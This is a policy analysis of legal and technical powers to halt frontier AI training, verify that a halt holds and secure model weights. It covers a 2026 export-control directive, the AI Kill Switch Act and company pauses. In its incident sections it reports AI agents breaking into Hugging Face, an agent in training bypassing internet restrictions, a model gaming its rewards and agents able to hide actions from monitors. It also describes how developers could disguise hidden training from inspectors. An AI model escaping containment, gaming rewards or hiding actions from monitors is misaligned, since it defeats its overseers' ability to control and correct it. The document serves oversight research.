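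Under Jackson's reasoning, if Congress passed a law that let officials shut down models but left the weights with developers, a president who then seized weights could be in a weaker legal position than today. A court could conclude that Congress had deliberately chosen the milder power. Legislators who want custody to remain available should therefore address it in the same bill, even if only to say that they have not decided.

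The president might lose in court and still get much of what he wanted, because technicians can copy weights in minutes. Returning a seized steel mill ends the government's possession of it, but to give up weights, the government would have to delete its copy and convince the company that it had.

### The June 2026 directive

Export controls can take effect quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for export to some or all countries, and under its rules an "export" can include showing an item to a foreigner inside the United States. The bureau normally publishes rules before it enforces them, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on that company alone. In August 2022, it used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

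Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then found that certain prompts could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

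Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign national could access either model, whether in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

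Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. It argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws, and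 all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. They help show how much the bypass added to an attacker's abilities, but not what an attacker could have done with Mythos 5.

Outsiders still can't judge the dispute properly because the letter is unpublished. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything known about it came secondhand, often from people with a stake. A single-source report attributed the controls partly to fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

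Lawyers disagree about the legal basis for the export controls on advanced AI models. Perez treats it as unstated, but the law firm Mayer Brown reports two grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

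Both grounds had weaknesses. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or code. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive answers, but never the weights. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. A regulation about particular countries' spies is also an odd basis for a rule covering every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

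The government restored access in stages. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic also promised expanded early access for government testers, faster reports of bypasses and computing power for official research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

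The episode was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It showed that a government could shut down a commercial model in one evening without any AI statute. It did not test a halt to training, although the ban on foreign employees might have come close to one if it had lasted, because engineers can't easily train a model further if they may not use it. A laboratory might have to suspend the work if much of its research staff lost access. An export control can forbid a company to share its weights with foreigners, but it gives the government no right to hold those weights. Export controls also generally don't apply to weights that a developer has already published.

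### What Executive Order 14409 declines to authorize

Ten days before the directive, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directs officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a company could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Perez, section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new AI models. The order contains nothing that could force anyone to stop, apart from an instruction to the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking.

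The disclaimer only stops officials from citing the framework as authority for compulsory licensing. They can still use another law to similar effect, as Commerce did ten days later. Companies then had to decide whether to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, knowing that the same government could send them a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. OpenAI agreed under protest to delay GPT-5.6 that month, even though the arrangement was voluntary.

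Later initiatives have added no power to halt training or seize weights. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six companies signed on September 29, recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for stopping a system. The Justice Department's new task force can coordinate lawsuits under existing law. A president may create such bodies by order, but can give them only the authority over private companies that Congress or the Constitution has given him.

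### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The details below come from the July 13 draft on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

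The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and other noncommercial uses.

Both thresholds could exclude dangerous models. Because training gets cheaper every year, a later copy of a covered model might fall below the $100 million threshold. The revenue test is a more immediate problem. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading the bill would not have covered it until January 2027 at the earliest. The secretary could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one technology when the department updates its definitions, which the bill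 requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. Without such a rule, a company would have a good argument for ignoring an emergency order.

**What triggers an order.** The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
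- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, and disobeying instructions in a setting such as critical infrastructure.

Three of the four require no injury, so the government could act earlier than under a rule based only on harm. But each must already have happened. Neither an alarming score on a test for dangerous capabilities nor a theft of weights by human hackers would be enough.

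The bill excludes any of these events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and companies would do less of it if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. But the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

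The government could reply that the exclusion should end when a model escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that its test was still running. Adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would settle the point without discouraging tests.

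**What the secretary can order.** Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, end all access, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut a system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated response, starting with slowing a model or disabling one capability and including moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. In an emergency, the secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

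Training is not among the listed actions. The order "may include" those actions, so the secretary could argue that it may also include others, such as stopping a training run. The company would answer that every listed action concerns a model in use, and that the bill's heading refers to "deployment corrections". A court might accept either reading. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have explicitly covered training by requiring developers to be able to shut down a training run, as well as the model and any derivatives they controlled.

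After an order, the company must preserve the weights and the system's operating data, even if it would rather delete a dangerous model. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks through audits, data or on-site inspections. The weights would stay with the company. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers and would rely on each company to carry out the order. Officials could restrict the company, as they can a bank, but could not send in the equivalent of a bank receiver to take control.

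A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company would know the outcome within a week of receiving the order. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Unlike the banking law, the bill does not bar courts from suspending an order while they consider it.

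The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for when a company may turn its model back on. A company could fix the original problem and still depend on the secretary's goodwill. Anthropic was in that position in June and got its models back through negotiation.

**Penalties.** The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Fines that large would ruin a company near the $500 million revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep most of its revenue. The attorney general could also sue, and executives who ignored a judge's order could face contempt of court. If these measures failed, the government would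 need to take custody of the model weights, which the bill does not authorize.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to solve such problems. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns that officials are more likely to misuse it and that companies might treat its requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety". The worry about a false baseline seems stronger for rules about how thoroughly to test a model than for a shutdown requirement, where the main question is whether the company can turn the model off. The risk of misuse is more serious because one cabinet secretary makes the decision and the two officials consulted cannot veto it.

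Evidence from past incidents gives the bill some support. Perez studied 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those cases, a stop would have been feasible but the means did not exist, and in 506 the missing element was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. An emergency power would help in cases like those. Among 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision, however, 30 lacked the technical means to stop the system, which supports the bill's requirement to build those means in advance. Both findings need caution. Most of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez also had two language models sort the incidents, and they disagreed about whether a stop was feasible in about 40 percent of cases before he resolved the differences.

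By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wanted it passed before the end of the session. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is the only one of these bills that mentions nationalization. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures",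 if such systems seemed likely to arise. Congress would need to pass another law to carry out any of these proposals.

The bill's more immediate but less noticed power is to make developers hand over code, training data and model weights whenever the department needs them for the program. Anyone who refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. Developers who complied would give the government a working set of weights, which no other measure discussed here would regularly provide. The government would still not have custody, because developers would keep their own copies and could go on training and running them. The bill also has no detailed rules on how the department must guard the weights or when it must delete them, a serious omission for an agency that might soon hold copies of every frontier model in the country. The senators introduced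 the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee but has not become law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI rules for three years. They developed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) from that draft, and it covers risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. These weaker forms of supervision could supply evidence for a halt but would not authorize the government to order one.

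The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is mostly about state powers. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding new substantive obligations in those areas. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would instead keep more protective state laws, but no new bill text had followed a week later. Even if states keep their powers, they have few legal means to halt a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither lets officials interrupt a model.

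The clearest proposal for stopping a training run is still the 72-hour emergency order from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would fill the Kill Switch Act's gap on training and add the time limit the Act lacks. But it is a blueprint, and like the others it contains no procedure for moving the weights.

### The European Union's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to require providers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of penalties at the Kill Switch Act's maximum rate.

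Article 93 could let the Commission keep a model off the European market, but it doesn't mention training runs or the transfer of weights. An American developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep training it in the United States. A separate rule requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button, but Perez notes that the companies and people using the systems control the button and no public authority may press it.

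Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to hold back or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each company judges the risks of its own model, so the promise is least useful when a developer underestimates the danger.

### What each power reaches

The table compares these laws and proposals. "Operate" means the government or its appointee runs the model. The table omits the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government operate certain seized nuclear facilities, because that act was not written for software.

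| Power | Halt | Preserve | Custody | Operate | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (if extended) | Indirectly, by diverting chips or work | No | No | No | No |
| IEEPA | Only through limits on foreign dealings | Can freeze foreign-owned property | Only from foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack | No | No |
| Export controls | Indirectly, by barring foreign staff | No | No | No | No |
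| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Arguably, by closing data centers | No | Arguably, of the machines | Arguably | No |
| Federal investigation or search warrant | No | Yes | No, though agents may copy weights as evidence | No | No |
| FTC consumer protection powers | Possibly, in a settlement | Yes, during an investigation | No | No | Yes, in past settlements over misused data |
| President without a statute | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful after *Youngstown* | Doubtful | Doubtful |
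| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Not expressly; stops models in use | Yes, by the company | No | No | No |
| S. 2938 (bill) | No; can block release | No | No, but the government can demand a copy | For testing | No |
| ARI emergency order (proposal) | Yes, for 72 hours unless a court extends it | Unclear | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No; can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No | No | No |

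## How would a training run be stopped, and how would anyone know it had stopped?

If Congress gave officials the power to halt training, a few engineers could probably stop a known run within hours of an order. Showing that the company running it was not training anything elsewhere would be much harder, because the same chips can switch between training models and serving customers within a day.

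### Stopping the run

A large developer runs many jobs at once, often in several data centers and partly on rented machines. Officials would start with the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. It lists each job, who started it and how many chips it occupies. They would compare this list with the developer's leases, cloud contracts and electricity bills to check whether the developer had left out a cluster. Any cloud provider that rented machines to the developer would also need to be served with an order. Perez notes that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown. None of the instruments in force that he surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

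The engineers would then save a final checkpoint. Resuming the run exactly requires the weights, a record of how far the run had got through its data, and the optimizer state, which is a set of running averages that determines how far each weight moves at the next step. Developers routinely save all of this, so the engineers would only need to do it off schedule.

The steps may need a different order during reinforcement learning, because the model could be using tools when the run is halted. If it is doing something dangerous, the engineers should first cut off its tools and network access and settle for the last automatic checkpoint. Even then, Perez points out, other systems may keep carrying out instructions the model has already issued.

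Canceling a job takes one command, but the job may not stay canceled. Because chips fail often, developers set up their clusters to restart interrupted jobs automatically. The engineers would have to turn off automatic restarts, withdraw everyone's permission to submit training jobs, and lock the checkpoints so that no new job could load them. They would also have to withdraw permission from AI agents, which may be able to start experiments without a person's approval.

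Finally, the engineers would copy the logs, code and settings to separate storage and record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. They should do this before anyone cuts the power, because that can corrupt the logs. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey specifies the order of the steps in a stop.

An orderly stop wastes very little computation. If a 90-day run saves a checkpoint every hour, even a power failure just before a save would lose only one hour out of 2,160, or about 0.05 percent of the run. Developers sometimes choose to discard far more. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

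Idle hardware costs more. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the larger of Barnett's two cluster sizes, 100,000 GPUs, costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for a two-week halt and $432 million for 90 days. The price is an assumption because large developers rarely disclose what they pay for computing. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost a tenth as much. The developer could recover some of the money by using the chips to serve customers, if the order allowed that. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the lost time would probably matter more than the idle chips, especially if its rivals kept training.

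### What the order must cover

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish three activities that authorities may need to restrict: training, post-training and inference. Post-training covers the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that follow initial training. Limits on inference matter most if a dangerous model already exists.

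A halt order could be drawn more or less widely:

| What the order stops | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|
| Only the largest run | Train smaller models, improve finished ones, and use any of them for research |
| All pre-training | Improve finished models through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and use them for research |
| All changes to weights | Use existing models to write code, analyze old experiments and plan the next run |
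| All changes to weights and all use of models for AI research | Serve customers with existing models; human researchers could still plan |

An order to halt only the largest run would let most of the research continue. The developer could divide a 100,000-GPU cluster among ten runs of 10,000 GPUs each and use them to test methods for the halted run. When the order ended, the developer might finish the halted model faster or start again with a better design. The order would still delay one very large model, which could be enough if the danger came only from scale.

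A limit on training computation has a loophole unless it counts all the computation that went into the weights. Suppose an order bans runs above 10²⁶ operations. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, save a checkpoint, and call the next 6 × 10²⁵ a new run. Each run would be legal, but the final model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

Fine-tuning is harder to deal with. It can add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard at little cost, so an order that ignored it would be weak. But many businesses pay developers to fine-tune older models for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. A sensible order would ban fine-tuning of the dangerous model and its close relatives, and allow small fine-tuning jobs on a list of older models.

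A company's internal use of its models matters because models now do some of the research. OpenAI announced in September that it had a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could produce rapid gains in efficiency through inference alone. A ban on all training would stop most of the experiments these models run, which usually involve training small models, but they could still write code and analyze results. An order would therefore need a separate clause on who may run the most capable models inside the company, and for what purposes.

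A company can voluntarily restrict the use of its own model without having to stop any training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

The order should also say what happens to safety research, much of which involves training. A complete ban would stop work on fixing the model that caused the alarm. A general exemption would be easy to abuse, because training that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful as well. Officials could approve safety runs one at a time and let inspectors watch them.

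### Checking that training has stopped

Most research on verifying a halt is about treaties between rival states, which cannot search each other's buildings and must assume the other might cheat. Officials checking an American company would have an easier job because they could subpoena its bills, question its engineers under oath and put inspectors in its data centers the same day.

On-site inspection is the most widely favored method. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspections or to continuous monitoring of data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says inspections could start now, but that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous coverage. Those limits are a serious problem for a worldwide treaty, but less so for a single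 company with a few large sites. The main weakness of inspections is that a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers, so an inspector who only walks the aisles can confirm that the chips are there but not what they are doing.

Electricity readings give outside monitors a rough indication of whether training has stopped. If each GPU and its supporting equipment draw about 1 kilowatt, a 100,000-GPU cluster draws about 100 megawatts, and a complete shutdown would be obvious on the meter. But if the developer switched the chips to serving customers, the total might hardly change. The pattern of power use could still reveal training, because chips in a large run work in step and their power use rises and falls together, while customer demand follows the time of day. However, secret training on 1,000 GPUs would add only 1 percent to the total, which ordinary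 changes in demand could hide.

Researchers are trying to solve this by measuring closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw during training, inference and unrelated work. Some recordings contain training hidden inside work the operator declared as serving customers, the kind of cheating an inspector would most need to catch. A developer that knew how the detector worked could try to disguise the pattern, for example by running pointless calculations at the same time.

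Network traffic can also help show whether training has stopped, because chips training one model must keep exchanging updates, while a finished model can run on a few chips with little contact with the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests limiting the speed of the links between chips so that they can still run finished models but can't do large-scale training. If inspectors capped the links between small groups of chips at 10 gigabits a second, sending a one-terabyte update would take about 13 minutes, and a run with 100,000 updates would spend two and a half years on communication alone.

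But developers are learning to train across separate clusters that exchange updates much less often. With one exchange every hundred steps, the communication in this example would take only nine days, though the model might learn less from each step. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize than pre-training because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does for customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can check it later. The design is schematic, and inspectors would still have to work out what the traffic was for.

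Workload records are more specific. A 100,000-GPU cluster has 2.4 million GPU-hours available each day. If customer requests account for 1.9 million and idle time for 300,000, inspectors can ask about the other 200,000, enough to keep more than 8,000 GPUs busy all day. They can also check the customer figure against the company's billing. But the company writes the workload records. Barnett and colleagues caution that software monitoring may be easier to subvert than other methods, and they judge that it lacks even working prototypes. *How to Catch a GPU* treats audits of declared runs as a way to find false declarations afterward, so an audit might discover illegal training only once the new model exists.

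Disconnecting a cluster from power is the most reliable check, because an inspector can see that the power is off and the breaker is locked without having to tell training from inference. The draft treaty would require disconnection whenever other methods could not give enough assurance. Barnett also treats it as a last resort, because it ends all the useful work the chips were doing. If a company's customers include hospitals, officials would want to leave some clusters running and watch those more closely.

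None of these methods finds an undeclared cluster. People are more likely to reveal one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. A secret frontier run would need skilled engineers, any of whom could report it. But a small fine-tuning job on rented chips might need only one person, with no colleagues who could report it.

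For a short halt at one company, the best combination would be power readings at each site, a block on new training jobs that the company could not lift alone, and inspectors with their own access to the scheduler. Together these would give good evidence of whether training had stopped on the declared clusters. To detect training anywhere else, officials would depend on financial records and informants.

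### The company pauses of 2026

The closest real cases are pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves. Each company chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to restart.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When the company announced this on August 18, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued to test the new safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work also went on.

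OpenAI reviewed each research workload separately before restarting it, required stronger isolation from the internet and more monitoring, and moved safety work to the new systems first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on August 28 but still held back some small experiments. This is a useful model for lifting a government order, because one unresolved problem doesn't have to keep the whole company idle.

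The August measures were much narrower than a general halt. Perez observes that OpenAI kept developing Astra, its next flagship model, and paused only the internal work that did not meet the new security controls. The government apparently had to rely on the company for information. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

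On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions, and the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert (Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). A month earlier, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert was in that class, staff took five times as long. Regulators should therefore make developers rehearse stopping a run, not just certify that they have a way to do it.

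OpenAI then extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It promised not to lift the pause until it had confirmed the repair and looked for other weaknesses by attacking its own systems. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1.

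Even the length of this pause is unclear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which fits a start on September 20, when OpenAI stopped the first run. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to pause more widely to September 25, which would make the general pause about six days long. OpenAI's restart statement mentions reinforcement learning and inference but not pre-training, so an outsider can't tell whether pre-training ever stopped.

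Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, for several weeks over the summer. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape them. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better classifier. Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused or how much of its training they represented.

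The company had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. According to Perez, the company disclosed neither this freeze nor the February rollback at the time. If a leading developer can discard days of training without the public noticing, the public would probably also miss a halted run restarting.

Outsiders had very little to check. The August posts from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no job records or power readings. METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the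 two organizations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Inspectors trying to verify a halt could not fully trust activity logs that an agent was able to evade.

### Who stops AI systems, and how often

Perez's incident study offers a broader record and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but it covers systems already in use rather than training runs. Its data come from a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses, so they predate both the June export-control directive and the Hugging Face break-in.

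Among the 241 stops in the study, the most common kind was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product:

| How the system stopped | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| Order from a government agency | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Built-in switches account for only 13 percent of the stops. Of the systems that acted with little supervision, 32 percent were stopped, compared with 18 percent of the least autonomous ones. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over.

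The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop dangerous systems. A company that quietly shuts down a faulty model before it does harm is unlikely to appear in the database, and Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. The two language models that sorted the incidents could also both make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen for their difficulty or importance, he changed five. His classification of how autonomous each system was is among the least reliable parts of the data, so the difference between 32 and 18 percent should be treated with some caution.

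The seven instruments with binding stop requirements in Perez's legal survey deal with running systems, services or a model's place on the market, not training. Only three of them, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The survey is not a complete list of the world's AI laws, and it leaves out general powers such as the export controls the United States used in June.

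Perez proposes that the law require a working way to stop an AI system at every point where someone could interrupt it, and provide emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. He would also give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. For training runs, that right may be the most urgent of the three, because OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can stop a run, but nobody outside the companies can yet confirm that they have stopped one.

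## How would every copy be found and secured, and by whom?

Engineers can stop a training run with a few commands, but the weights stay on hundreds of machines, and a custodian would have to control every copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that a less secure extra copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. The custodian would therefore have to start by locating all the copies.

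### Where the copies are

During training, the chips usually hold many copies of the weights in working memory, because separate groups of chips process different data with the same model. Those copies disappear when the job ends. Checkpoints remain in storage, and a careful developer backs up some of them at a second site.

Once the model is finished, the developer loads it onto serving clusters, the machines that handle customers' requests. Each group of chips that can run the model by itself is called a replica and holds a full copy of the weights. Some replicas run in the developer's data centers and others at cloud companies, which may also store a copy in each region so that they can start new replicas quickly.

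Customers and outside evaluators usually send questions to a model over the internet and never receive the weights. OpenAI described this as its practice in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which also named Microsoft as OpenAI's technology partner. A classified network has no internet connection, so a government agency that uses a model on one needs a copy of the weights there.

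Developers also adapt existing models by fine-tuning them for particular tasks, or compress them by storing each weight less precisely so that they need less memory. Either version may keep the dangerous ability. A distilled model is trained on the original's answers, so it may have learned the same ability even though it contains none of the original weights. A custody order should cover every model derived from the seized weights and require tests of any model distilled from them.

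The table below gives an inventory for an imaginary developer whose model has a trillion weights and takes up one terabyte when it serves customers. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Location | Copies | Who can list them |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training chips | 50 | The developer, until the job ends |
| Checkpoints | 200 | The developer |
| Backups of checkpoints | 20 | The developer, if staff recorded them all |
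| Replicas in the developer's data centers | 200 | The developer |
| Fine-tuned and compressed versions | 60 | The developer, though perhaps under other names |
| Replicas run by three cloud partners | 300 | The cloud partners |
| Stored copies at the cloud partners, in four regions each | 12 | The cloud partners |
| Classified government networks | 2 | The agencies that use them |
| Outside evaluators | 0 | Not applicable, since they only send questions |
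| Staff laptops and forgotten experiments | Unknown | Possibly nobody |

There are 844 known copies. The developer could list 530 of them from its own records, but the custodian would have to ask the cloud partners and the agencies about the other 314, or 37 percent of the total. A thief needs only one copy, and a search that found 99 percent of the 844 would still miss about eight.

The last row is the most worrying. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a task force on protecting AI data centers, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, although she expected developers to phase this out. Even a developer that is trying hard can overlook a copy, as OpenAI did with a checkpoint after the Hugging Face break-in.

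A custodian can independently check the developer's list of copies. RAND points out that because weights are so large, unauthorized copying is easier to notice than the theft of a document. Technicians could search storage systems for very large files and network logs for very large transfers, then compare both with the cloud bills.

Encryption would make the job much smaller, because many copies can share a few keys. Suppose the developer, its three cloud partners and one agency each run a system that issues keys for their stored copies. A custodian who took over those five systems could lock every stored copy that depends on them, including forgotten ones. This would not secure unencrypted copies or running replicas. A running replica has already decrypted its weights, so the custodian would have to shut it down or control the machines it runs on.

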